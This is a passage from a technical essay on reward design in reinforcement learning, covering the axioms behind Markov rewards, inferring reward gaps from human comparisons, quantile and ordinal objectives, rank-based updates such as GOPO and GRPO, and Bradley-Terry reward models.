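where the empty history has a utility of 0 and lotteries still have average utilities. One direction of the proof takes a single line. Define r(t) as the utility of step t alone, let B be the empty history, and the equation for differences turns into this one. Applying it step after step gives the familiar discounted sum of rewards. Since γ can vary from step to step, the theorem also covers episodes that end and tasks without discounting.

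The reward is unique up to scale, but not up to shift, as the earlier example of prolonged hospital stays showed.

So Sutton's reward hypothesis is true of exactly the goals that satisfy the five axioms, given two assumptions. The first is that a goal is a preference over distributions of finite histories. The second is that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some point onwards, the histories it produces are always at least as good. The second assumption is only one possible way to handle endless tasks.

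### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) looked for tasks that no Markov reward can express. A task could be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. They found examples of all three types. In a grid world, for instance, no Markov reward makes the four policies that each always move in one direction better than all other policies.

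Their smallest interesting counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. In a medical version, a patient should get each of two drugs once, on Monday and Tuesday, in either order. Let y₁ and y₂ be Tuesday's rewards for drugs 1 and 2. If the patient gets drug 1 on Monday, drug 2 must earn more on Tuesday, so y₂ > y₁. If the patient gets drug 2 on Monday, drug 1 must earn more on Tuesday, so y₁ > y₂. No pair of real numbers satisfies both, and Monday's rewards can't help because they don't depend on Tuesday's drug.

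Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth axiom, since Monday's step reverses the preference between Tuesday's drugs instead of only shrinking it. Real numbers don't cause the failure, because a reward of 1 for switching solves the problem if Tuesday's state includes a record of Monday's drug.

Another counterexample requires the reward to distinguish between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. The two policies produce identical histories, so their returns are identical. Bowling and colleagues say that such policies serve a goal equally well, which seems reasonable.

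Abel and colleagues also measured how often Markov rewards fail. They sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all cases, some of the sets had no matching reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. But people's goals aren't random sets of policies, so we can't infer much about practical tasks from these rates.

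The same paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward for a finite environment or shows that none exists. The algorithm needs rewards that can take infinitely many values. If rewards are limited to finitely many values, a version of the problem is NP-hard, so it probably has no efficient algorithm. Real-valued rewards therefore have a computational advantage as well as being able to represent preferences over gambles.

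### What comparisons reveal

The doctor in the search above compared gambles, but in practice people usually compare finished episodes, such as two answers from a language model. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, studied what an agent can learn from these comparisons. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They assume that each episode i has a hidden reward rᵢ, and that a person prefers episode 1 to episode 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂). The link function σ turns a gap in reward into a choice probability. The popular Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

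Their Lemma 3 covers people who never make mistakes. An episode can end in state s₁, s₂ or s₃, and everyone always prefers s₁ to s₂, s₂ to s₃ and s₁ to s₃. Action a leads to s₁ or s₃ with equal probability, and action b leads to s₂. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit the comparisons and make b the better action, since a averages −0.25. Rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5 fit equally well but make a the better action, since it averages 0.25. The treatment example has the same problem, and collecting more comparisons of the same states wouldn't help.

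Mistakes in people's comparisons make it easier to infer how far apart outcomes are in value. Suppose people prefer s₁ to s₂ 70% of the time and s₂ to s₃ 80% of the time, and the engineer knows that these probabilities are a logistic function of the difference in value. Inverting that function gives differences of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847 and ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.386, so s₂ lies about 62% of the way from s₃ to s₁. A ranking doesn't contain this information. Under this model, people contradict themselves more often when two outcomes are close in value, so the rate of disagreement measures the distance. If people never contradicted themselves, their answers would be the same whether the distance was large or small.

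The noise is useful only if it is substantial. With a logistic link, the better outcome is preferred 99.3% of the time when the reward gap is 5 and 99.995% of the time when it is 10, so a hundred comparisons could easily be unanimous at either gap. For this reason, Wang and colleagues assume in their positive results that the link's slope never falls below some minimum, and they need more comparisons as that minimum shrinks.

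They also assume that the link is known, and Lemma 2 shows why. If the 70% and 80% from before still hold and people prefer s₁ to s₃ 90.3% of the time, two different links fit all three percentages.

| Link | Rewards for s₁, s₂ and s₃ | Chance of s₁ at which a gamble between s₁ and s₃ equals s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.847, 0, −1.386 | 62.1% |
| 0.5 + x for gaps up to 0.3, then a gentler slope | 0.2, 0, −0.3 | 60% |

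If action a leads to s₁ with probability 61% and to s₃ otherwise, it is worse than a certain s₂ under the logistic link and better under the other one. Perfect knowledge of the environment and of every choice probability doesn't settle which action is best. (The paper's appendix prints the probabilities of s₁ and s₃ the other way round, which would make b the best action under both links.)

In this example, picking the wrong action loses only about 1% of the difference between s₁ and s₃, but the loss could be larger with other links. As long as the link is increasing, the percentages imply that the gap between s₂ and s₃ is larger than the gap between s₁ and s₂. The break-even chance is therefore above 50%, though it could be 90%. Knowing that it is above 50% is enough to rule out an even gamble between s₁ and s₃, so noise helps somewhat even when the link is unknown.

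Some algorithms try to avoid using the link. Zhang's (2025) *Sign-SZPO* estimates only whether a change to the policy raises or lowers its value, not by how much. Zhang proves that, under conditions the paper describes as mild, this is enough to converge to a stationary policy, one that no small change improves to first order. Those conditions must rule out cases like the example in Lemma 2. There, whether switching from b to a raises the value depends on the link, so no algorithm can recover the sign from those comparisons.

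Inferring strength of preference from noise in people's choices also assumes that everyone shares the same reward. If 70% of choices favour one drug, every patient may lean towards it slightly, or 70 patients in 100 may slightly prefer it while the other 30 strongly prefer the alternative. In the second case, the alternative may have the higher average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that with two or more types of user, comparisons aren't enough to determine which option has the higher average reward unless the algorithm also gets some information about the annotators.

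### Dropping an axiom

Each axiom excludes some preferences, and several of the unusual reward structures are ways to represent what one of them excludes.

| Axiom dropped | Structure that can represent the preference |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Vectors, compared component by component |
| Transitivity | Pairwise preferences that can run in a circle |
| Independence | Quantile objectives, such as the median outcome |
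| Continuity | Lexicographic rewards |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Rewards that depend on earlier steps |

A doctor who won't trade health against cost can still prefer a treatment that is both healthier and cheaper. If one treatment is healthier and the other is cheaper, the doctor neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Separate scores for health and cost preserve this gap in the doctor's preferences, while combining them into one number would force a ranking. Ordinal rewards leave a similar gap when a doctor has ranked the outcomes but has no view about gambles. The doctor's preferences over lotteries are then incomplete, and an algorithm can compare lotteries only by stochastic dominance.

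Cycles can arise when a group makes the comparisons. Suppose one doctor ranks three treatments A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three doctors prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each doctor is consistent, but no scores can reproduce the majority's choices, because A would have to score higher than itself. For preferences like these, Wang and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. One always exists if the policy can be random, and in this example it picks each treatment a third of the time.

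Quantile objectives are attractive because they need only a ranking of outcomes, but they can violate independence. Suppose a doctor judges treatments by their median outcome and must choose between a drug that cures 60% of patients and leaves 40% worse, and a safe treatment that leaves everyone unchanged. The doctor prefers the drug because the median patient is cured. Now suppose that 40% of patients get worse before the doctor can treat them. Giving everyone else the drug cures only 36% of all patients, so the median patient gets worse. The safe treatment leaves 60% unchanged, including the median patient, so the doctor now prefers it. This violates independence because the preference reversed even though the added risk was the same for both treatments.

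Penalties for variance have the same effect. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the objective is the average return minus three times its variance. Always choosing 1 gives returns of 1 or 2 and a score of 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a return of 1 and a score of 1, so the agent does better by sometimes choosing 0 over 1. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and suggest adding the first reward to the state. That allows the agent to carry out the best policy, but the objective also violates independence. A guaranteed return of 2 scores higher than a guaranteed return of 1, yet an even chance of 2 or 1 scores 0.75, lower than a guaranteed 1.

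Continuity fails when an outcome is so unsafe that any chance of it, however small, is worse than every safe alternative, a case considered in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025). If that outcome is death, a gamble between a cure and death is worse than leaving the patient unchanged at every chance of a cure below 100%, and better at exactly 100%, so no probability makes the two options equally good. The paper builds on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, which shows that if preferences satisfy the other three axioms, utilities still exist but may be vectors that have to be compared lexicographically, with later components used only to break ties. The components are still real numbers, and the agent still averages them, weighted by probability.

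### Whether the axioms are binding

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* argues that writing down a Markov reward forces the goal to satisfy all five axioms, and that designers should ask whether this is appropriate. Its main concern is completeness. It questions whether a walk on the beach and eating breakfast can be measured on the same scale, and quotes the philosopher Ruth Chang's observation that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as mass or length.

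The paper also appeals to the Allais paradox, which challenges independence. Many people prefer a guaranteed 1 million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. If u₀, u₁ and u₅ are the utilities of winning nothing, 1 million and 5 million, the first choice implies 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ and the second implies the opposite, so no utilities fit both choices, even though many people find both sensible.

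Bowling and colleagues reply to such evidence by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. People may choose inconsistently and still have goals that satisfy the axioms. This reply is plausible for careless errors, but less convincing for someone who sees the calculation and stands by both choices.

A more ambitious defence is that agents who violate the axioms can be led into losses. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and currently has A. It will pay a euro to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It then has A again but is three euros poorer. Decision theorists call this a money pump.

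The doctor who cares about the median is vulnerable too. Before knowing which patients will get worse early, the doctor would pay to commit to the safe treatment for the rest. Once that danger has passed, the doctor would pay to get out of the commitment and use the drug. Bowling and colleagues formulate a principle, sequential consistency, that forbids such reversals. Under this principle, the best way to continue after some history shouldn't depend on what might have happened instead. Independence implies sequential consistency, and they think sequential consistency is much harder to reject than independence. Maximising one reward subject to a limit on the average of another also violates sequential consistency.

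These arguments are weaker than they look. The agent loses money only if someone offers the right trades in the right order and the agent accepts each one without looking ahead. An agent trained for a single task may never encounter such a sequence, and one that foresees the third swap can refuse the first. The doctor can avoid paying twice by choosing a plan at the start and keeping to it, which a policy trained to maximise the median from the start of the episode does automatically. Learning such a plan is harder, however, because methods such as Q-learning compute the best action from the current state onwards, and that action may no longer match the plan that was best at the start.

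Incomplete preferences call for a similar precaution. An agent that can't compare A with B might swap A for B, and later swap B for a slightly worse version of A. It can prevent this by remembering that it once had A and refusing anything worse than A.

Violating continuity doesn't expose an agent to this kind of money pump. A doctor who puts avoiding death above everything else can be consistent. But for that doctor, any reduction in the risk of death, however small, outweighs every other benefit, so comfort and cost matter only when two treatments carry exactly the same risk.

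## Algorithms that use only the order of rewards

A ranking of outcomes doesn't determine whether the doctor should choose the safe treatment or the risky one, but an agent that receives only tiers still has to choose. Every algorithm for ordinal rewards therefore adds a rule to the ranking. Two of these rules replace the mean, and a third replaces the reward in the policy gradient with a rank.

### Quantiles

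Outcomes such as "cured" and "worse" can be ranked but not averaged. When a treatment's outcomes are ordered from worst to best, the τ-quantile is the outcome a fraction τ of the way along. At τ = 0.5 this is the median, which Gilbert and Weng (2016), in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, describe as the ordinal counterpart of the mean. Optimising a low quantile makes an agent cautious, and optimising a high one makes it optimistic. Industry also uses quantiles where numerical values are available. Gilbert and Weng mention that Amazon optimises the 99.9% quantile for its cloud services because it wants nearly all its customers, not just the average one, to get good service.

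The quantile can be defined in two ways, which differ only when the dividing line falls exactly between two tiers. The lower quantile is the lowest tier such that at least a fraction τ of patients end up there or below. The upper quantile is the highest tier such that at least 1 − τ end up there or above. The risky treatment cures exactly half of its patients, so its lower median is "worse" and its upper median is "cured". The median of the safe treatment is "unchanged", so an agent that uses lower medians picks the safe treatment and one that uses upper medians picks the risky one. The doctor's ranking gives no reason to prefer either definition.

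Quantiles also leave out most of the distribution. A drug that cures 51% of patients and makes the other 49% worse has the same median outcome as a drug that cures 51% and leaves the other 49% unchanged, although the second drug is better.

A quantile of tiers is hard to learn by gradient. Most small changes to the policy don't affect the quantile, and when it does change, it jumps a whole tier, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Paul Weng's papers of 2011 and 2012 computed quantile-optimal policies by linear programming instead. Gilbert and Weng prove a lemma that suggests another approach. For a fixed tier g, finding the policy that ends at g or below as rarely as possible is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with a reward of 1 for ending above g and 0 otherwise. The best achievable quantile is the lowest tier g for which even this policy ends at g or below with probability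 at least τ. For example, if no policy can get the share of patients who end up worse below 30%, or the share who end up unchanged or worse below 60%, the best achievable median is "unchanged".

Their algorithm, Quantile Q-learning, extends Q-learning with two coupled learning processes that run at different speeds. They tested it on a simple model of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*. Under a quantile objective, the best plan can change partway through, as it did with the median in the last section, so they have the agent commit to its original plan.

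Jiang, Hu and Peng (2022), in *Quantile-Based Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, do the same for neural-network policies. One process tracks the current quantile q of the return and the other adjusts the policy. Raising a quantile means lowering the probability that the return G falls at or below q, and the gradient of that probability is

∇P(G ≤ q) = E[1(G ≤ q) ∇log π],

where 1(G ≤ q) is 1 if the return is at or below q and 0 otherwise, and log π is the log-probability of the episode's actions. The direction of the update therefore depends on one bit per episode. They prove convergence to the best policy under certain conditions, and in their experiments the method beat existing algorithms at the quantile objective. However, they start with numerical rewards and add them up, so only the comparison of finished episodes is ordinal.

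The jumps also complicate theoretical guarantees. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (2025) bounds how much an agent loses while learning, compared with the best quantile policy. The bound requires an extra assumption about how outcomes are distributed near the quantile, because otherwise a small error in an estimated probability could move the quantile a long way.

### The probability of winning

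The other common replacement for the mean is the probability that one treatment's outcome beats another's, with ties counting half. The third treatment from the last section, which cures 60% of patients and leaves 40% worse, beats the safe treatment with probability 0.6. The original risky treatment beats the safe one with probability 0.5, which is a tie. This measure ignores how much worse the losing outcome is, so a treatment that cured 51% of patients and killed the rest would beat leaving everyone unchanged.

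Against a fixed opponent, this criterion is an average. If each outcome's grade is its chance of beating the opponent, the treatment's win probability is the mean grade of its outcomes.

| Opponent | Worse | Unchanged | Cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe treatment | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Treatment that cures 60% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

"Unchanged" lies halfway between "worse" and "cured" in the first row, and 40% of the way in the second. So the algorithm uses magnitudes, but they come from the competing treatment, not from the doctor's beliefs about patients.

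### Ordinal Q-learning and ordinal DQN

Zap and colleagues built their version of Q-learning on win probabilities. For each state s and action a, it stores a vector D(s, a) with one entry per tier. When the agent receives tier i and moves to state s′, the algorithm updates

D(s, a) ← D(s, a) + α[eᵢ + γD(s′, a*) − D(s, a)],

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, and a* is the action that currently ranks highest in s′. This is the usual Q-learning rule with a vector in place of the reward. Each entry is an ordinary value estimate for an agent that earns 1 whenever tier i arrives, so it estimates how many times tier i will arrive, with later arrivals discounted.

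Suppose there are three tiers and D(s, a) is (0.5, 1, 0.5). The agent receives the middle tier, and the best action in the next state has the vector (0, 1, 1). With γ = 0.9, the target is (0, 1, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1, 1) = (0, 1.9, 0.9). With α = 0.1, D(s, a) moves a tenth of the way to the target, to (0.45, 1.09, 0.54). Dividing each entry by the total gives probabilities of about 0.22, 0.52 and 0.26. The algorithm ranks the actions in a state by each one's average probability of beating the others.

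The deep version, ordinal DQN, has a separate network for each action, with one output per tier. Backpropagation fits the outputs to the same target. Ordinal DQN keeps the standard DQN components, such as a memory of past steps that it trains on repeatedly.

Dividing by the total discards duration, so an action followed by three days in the middle tier gets the same probabilities as one followed by thirty. That may be right for tiers, since the doctor hasn't said whether a longer spell in the middle tier is good or bad, but it is a drawback in tasks where duration matters. The algorithm's comparison is also a little odd. Zap and colleagues assume that an action in a given state always leads to the same next state, so under a fixed policy the spread over tiers comes from different moments in one episode and not from luck. The win probability then compares a random moment after one action with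 a random moment after another.

Zap and colleagues tested the algorithms on two standard problems: CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Acrobot, where it swings a two-part arm up to a target height. The ordinal versions received each reward's rank among the possible rewards. The numerical versions received either the original rewards or rewards altered by subtracting the lowest reward and dividing by 100.

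On CartPole, ordinal Q-learning scored higher than standard Q-learning after 400 episodes, and in runs of 10,000 episodes it reached the maximum score of 200 sooner. On Acrobot, standard Q-learning learned faster, but both succeeded in about 30% of episodes by the end. The deep versions followed a similar pattern. After 160 episodes of CartPole, ordinal and standard DQN both scored close to 150, while DQN with altered rewards stayed below 100, but after 1,000 episodes all three were about equal. On Acrobot, standard DQN led early, but after 1,000 episodes both standard and ordinal DQN succeeded nearly every time, while DQN with altered rewards succeeded 60% of the time.

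The results with the original rewards are more informative. They show that discarding magnitudes reduces performance only slightly on two easy problems, averaged over ten runs for Q-learning and five for DQN. The altered rewards are a less fair test, because shifting every reward by a constant can change the task. Acrobot normally gives −1 for each step until the arm reaches the target and 0 for reaching it. The alteration turns these into 0 and 0.01, so the agent is no longer penalised for each extra step and learns nothing until its first success. A method that normalised rewards would undo the division by 100 but not the shift.

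In the longest runs, the ordinal versions took anywhere from about the same time to about twice as long.

| Algorithm and problem | Episodes | Standard | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, CartPole | 50,000 | 355 s | 668 s |
| Q-learning, Acrobot | 50,000 | 4,150 s | 6,179 s |
| DQN, CartPole | 1,000 | 15,428 s | 15,527 s |
| DQN, Acrobot | 1,000 | 23,310 s | 47,756 s |

Zap and colleagues attribute the extra time in Q-learning to computing the win probabilities, and think that updating these incrementally would reduce it.

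### Winning in a circle

Suppose a doctor sorts recoveries into nine tiers, with 9 the best. Three treatments each have three possible outcomes, all equally likely:

- Treatment A leads to tier 2, 4 or 9.
- Treatment B leads to tier 1, 6 or 8.
- Treatment C leads to tier 3, 5 or 7.

A and B can be paired in nine equally likely ways. A's tiers 2 and 4 each beat only B's tier 1, and A's tier 9 beats all three of B's outcomes, so A wins five of the nine. Likewise, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Mathematicians call such sets intransitive dice.

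Here a single doctor has ranked every outcome consistently, so the cycle comes entirely from the rule for comparing gambles, unlike the earlier cycle, which came from disagreement among three doctors. Comparing medians doesn't produce a cycle. The medians are 4 for A, 6 for B and 5 for C, so B ranks first and A last, even though A beats B more often than not.

Zap and colleagues average over all the alternatives, which always produces a ranking. Here every treatment averages 0.5. But the average depends on which other treatments are available. Suppose the hospital stocks C under two brand names. A now averages (5 + 4 + 4)/27, or about 0.48, and B averages (4 + 5 + 5)/27, or about 0.52. The agent picks B, although A still beats B head to head and the two brands are identical. In a reinforcement learning problem, a redundant action could have the same effect.

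### Ranks in evolution strategies

A policy-gradient algorithm can use ranks more directly by sorting the sampled outcomes and multiplying each score vector ∇log π by a number that depends only on the outcome's rank. The idea comes from evolution strategies, which Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced in the 1960s and 1970s to optimise functions without derivatives. An evolution strategy generates a batch of candidate solutions, uses only their ranking to choose the best, and mutates those to make the next batch.

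Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, turned this into gradient ascent. Their method draws candidates z from a probability distribution with parameters θ, measures each candidate's fitness f(z), and estimates the gradient of average fitness by averaging f(z)∇log π(z; θ). This is the score-function estimator again, except that a sample is a complete solution, such as all the weights of a network, and not a single action. (They then adjust the gradient so that it doesn't depend on how θ describes the distribution.)

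The scale of fitness values therefore causes the same problems as the scale of rewards. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) warns that extreme fitness values can distort the gradient, which may make the search converge too early or become unstable. The remedy is fitness shaping, which replaces each fitness value with a utility based on its rank. If all the fitness values are positive, squaring them or taking their logarithms then leaves the utilities unchanged. *Natural Gradient Ascent in Evolutionary Games* (2022) also describes the widely used method CMA-ES as using fitness shaping, and adds that shaping can greatly speed up convergence.

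Researchers have used quite different utilities:

- *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) gives an evenly spaced version, rank/N − 0.5, where N is the number of samples and the best has rank N.
- *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* scales ranks to run from 0 to 1 and uses 2i − 1 for a rank i above 0.5, and 0 for everything in the lower half.
- *Non-Differentiable Supervised Learning with Evolution Strategies and Hybrid Methods* (2019) uses a logarithmic formula that also treats the lower half alike, and in which the best sample stands far above the second best.

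*Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* calls the choice of utilities arbitrary and treats it as one of the algorithm's tuning parameters. That is reasonable when each candidate has one fixed fitness, because the best candidate has the highest utility under any increasing utility function. But when outcomes depend on chance, the utilities determine which gambles the algorithm favors.

Suppose a policy picks the safe and the risky treatment equally often. In a large batch, a quarter of patients are worse, half are unchanged and a quarter are cured. With evenly spaced utilities and ties sharing their ranks, the two treatments have the same average utility, so the algorithm favours neither. With the second formula, a cured patient gets 0.75 on average, an unchanged one 0.125 and a worse one 0. The risky treatment averages 0.375 and the safe one 0.125, so the algorithm moves towards the risky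 treatment. It behaves as if "unchanged" were only a sixth of the way from "worse" to "cured". A formula that treated the upper half of the batch alike, instead of the lower half, would favour the safe treatment.

### GOPO

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, applied ranks to language models. Group Ordinal Policy Optimization is GRPO with a different advantage. The best of the G answers to a prompt gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. With rank ρ = 1 for the best answer, the advantage is

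A = 2 − 4(ρ − 1)/(G − 1).

Choi and colleagues use only the order of a reward model's scores because reward models usually learn from comparisons of answers, so they expect the order to be more reliable than the distances between scores.

The methods differ most when one score is extreme. The table also shows the logarithmic utilities from evolution strategies.

| Reward | GRPO | GOPO | Logarithmic utility |
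|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.58 | −2 | −0.20 |
| 0.2 | −0.53 | −1 | −0.20 |
| 0.3 | −0.47 | 0 | −0.12 |
| 0.4 | −0.42 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 2.00 | 2 | 0.44 |

GRPO makes the top answer more likely and the other four less likely by nearly equal amounts. GOPO also reinforces the second-best answer. If 5.0 is a mistake by the reward model, GOPO limits the damage because it still learns from the other four answers. But if the top answer really is that much better, GOPO reinforces a mediocre answer without justification. GOPO's even spacing is also a choice of numbers. Under the logarithmic formula, the gap between the top two answers is over half of the distance from worst to best, compared with a quarter under GOPO.

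The formula as written also requires a strict order, with no ties. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A group of eight correct answers then provides no learning signal for GRPO, which is appropriate, but GOPO would have to rank them arbitrarily or handle ties separately. Choi and colleagues propose GOPO for tasks without a checkable answer, where exact ties should be rare.

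Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained with GOPO or GRPO to summarise Reddit posts, chat and follow instructions, using eight answers per prompt. GPT-5 compared answers from the two methods after equal numbers of training steps, judging helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity and taking the majority. For the largest model, GOPO won between 52% and 61% of comparisons on summaries and between 46% and 59% on chat. The reported figures average about 57% and 53%. GOPO's advantage on summaries was smaller for the 4-billion-parameter model, with a win rate between 49% and 54% at the end of training.

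GOPO models also had higher average scores from the reward model throughout training, which is encouraging because that average depends on the reward magnitudes GOPO ignores. The paper also claims that GOPO matched GRPO's best validation score in about half the training steps. With the largest model, this took 100 steps on summaries and 125 on chat, and the paper reports results for these runs up to step 200.

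### Larger steps

There is a duller explanation for some of this speed. GOPO's advantages are larger. Choi and colleagues calculate that the expected squared noise in its update is

4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1))

times that of GRPO, which is about 1.7 for groups of eight. The reason is that GRPO's advantages always have a mean square of 1, while GOPO's have a mean square equal to this ratio. Taking the square root, GOPO's advantages are typically about 31% larger, and the factor is the same for every group without ties. If the rewards in a group happen to be evenly spaced, GOPO's advantages are simply GRPO's multiplied by this factor. Even if they follow a bell curve, values and ranks have a correlation of about 0.98 in large groups, so the methods differ in substance only when the scores are skewed or clumped.

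If progress were proportional to step size, a 31% larger step would cut the number of steps needed to about 76%. GOPO's figures of 100 and 125 out of 200 (50% and 62.5%) are lower, so scale alone probably doesn't explain the whole reduction. This calculation is rough because common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel a constant factor in the gradient. With such an optimiser, the larger advantages would matter mainly because they outweigh the penalty that keeps the model close to where it started.

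Choi and colleagues find that GOPO models move away from the starting model faster than GRPO models, which they attribute to GOPO's larger gradients. But they compare the two methods at equal numbers of steps, not at equal distances from the starting model. A simple control would space GOPO's advantages between −1.53 and 1.53, which gives groups of eight the same mean square advantage as GRPO. Until someone runs this control, or tunes GRPO's learning rate and penalty separately, the claim that ranks halve the training time is hard to assess.

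Another result in the paper is that GOPO's largest advantage stays at 2 as groups grow, while GRPO's can keep growing. Under GRPO, a single outlier's advantage can't exceed 2 in a group of 5, but it can reach 8 in a group of 65.

### What a ranked update maximises

An answer's rank depends on the other answers in its group, and those come from the same policy. This makes it unclear what GOPO is maximising.

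If an answer beats n of its G − 1 groupmates, its advantage is 4n/(G − 1) − 2. Averaged over random groupmates, this is 4w − 2, where w is the probability that the answer beats a fresh answer from the current policy. So each update makes the policy better at beating its current version, and the next update compares answers with those of the improved policy. Any policy beats an exact copy of itself half the time, so the average w stays at 0.5 throughout training.

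*Natural Variational Annealing for Multimodal Optimization* (2025) describes the same feature of fitness shaping, where the utility function changes at each iteration because it depends on the current search distribution. This change is often harmless. With a single prompt and a fixed score for each answer, the highest-scoring answer beats all the others under any policy, so the updates keep pushing towards it, as GRPO's do. Reward magnitudes start to matter when the network has to do worse on one prompt to do better on another, or when a penalty for drifting from the starting model must be balanced against the reward.

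Chance can make the moving target a real problem. Suppose the policy chooses among the three treatments that beat each other in a circle, picking A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. C has a 52.2% chance of beating the current policy, compared with 50% for A and 47.8% for B, so the update favours C. Once C is common, B does best against the policy, and once B is common, A does. The policy can keep cycling among the treatments in this way, even though nothing about the patients has changed.

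In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) split any reward based on pairs of answers into two parts. The symmetric part benefits both answers equally, as a bonus for being different from each other would. In the antisymmetric part, one answer gains exactly what the other loses, as in a contest. The antisymmetric part doesn't affect the group's total reward, but GRPO's update includes both parts when the group has more than two answers. They prove that such an update is in general not the gradient of any objective. Small steps along an objective's gradient keep increasing the objective, so they can't lead back to where they started, but updates with an antisymmetric part can.

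Training can succeed without an objective. Even a contest between three or more strictly ordered answers has an antisymmetric part that no objective can produce, yet the best answer wins. Without an objective, however, no fixed quantity is guaranteed to increase during training.

Rewards that depend on the group are becoming common for other reasons. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train translation models with a judge that reads all the candidate translations together, ranks them and assigns scores that follow the ranking. Judges that score translations one at a time often give several of them the same top score, which leaves GRPO with no differences to learn from. On a test set full of idioms and slang, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the human translation over a weaker one 51% of the time when it scored them separately and 89% when it saw them together. However, judging translations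 together makes each one's score depend on which others the policy happened to produce.

Gao and colleagues explain that subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, is harmless when each answer's reward depends on that answer alone. If an answer also affects the other answers' rewards, it changes the average, so GRPO gives it credit for lowering those rewards and penalises it for raising them. This is mostly benign when a judge scores relative quality, because an excellent translation lowers the others' scores by comparison.

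Subtracting the average reward does serious damage when the reward is meant to encourage variety. With two answers per prompt, a bonus for being different adds the same amount to both rewards, so it vanishes when GRPO subtracts their average. With four answers, GRPO keeps a third of the bonus's proper weight, and it keeps less than half with any number of answers. Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of opinion in various countries' survey data. GRPO with two answers per question raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, because the model converged on the majority opinion. With eight answers, the error was 0.18. Their corrected version, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with how much it changes the group's average reward, and it reduced the error to 0.08 with either group size.

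That correction doesn't work for GOPO. Ranks in a group always add up to the same total, so no answer can change the group's average, and Team-GRPO would give every answer an average advantage of zero. A model trained on rank-based rewards can therefore learn only from the tournament.

Ranking the policy's answers against a fixed set of answers from an older model makes the objective fixed. Each answer then has a constant probability of winning, which is an ordinary numerical reward between 0 and 1, so the policy can't keep cycling through the same answers. But the choice of opponent determines the size of the rewards, as it did for the treatments. Once the policy beats the older model almost every time, good answers and better ones get nearly the same reward.

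## Learning from pairwise comparisons

Most methods that learn from people's comparisons put rewards on a log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the win probability. This scale comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Win probabilities of 99% and 99.9% are almost the same when used directly as rewards, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9.

### From votes to a reward gap

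As before, the Bradley-Terry model passes the gap between two rewards through the logistic function σ:

P(A ≻ B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) compares predicted rewards to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

A network can learn the numbers by minimising the logistic loss, −log σ(r_w − r_l), where w is the answer that won a comparison and l the one that lost. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B, and let x be the gap r_A − r_B. The average loss is then

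−0.73 log σ(x) − 0.27 log(1 − σ(x)),

and its slope is σ(x) − 0.73. At x = 0 the slope is −0.23, so gradient descent widens the gap. It stops when σ(x) = 0.73, which happens at x = ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1.

If everyone prefers A, the slope never reaches zero, so the gap keeps growing during training and its fitted size depends on when the engineer stops.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

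Researchers had trained agents from comparisons before 2017, but on small problems. Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots without seeing the score. Their method has three parts that run at the same time.

1. Collect comparisons. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. This takes three to five seconds. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip. If the person can't compare the clips, the pair is thrown away.
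2. Fit a reward model. A network gives every step a reward, and the sum over each clip goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. The network has to work out for itself which moments made a clip better.
3. Optimise the policy. An ordinary policy-gradient algorithm maximises the predicted rewards.

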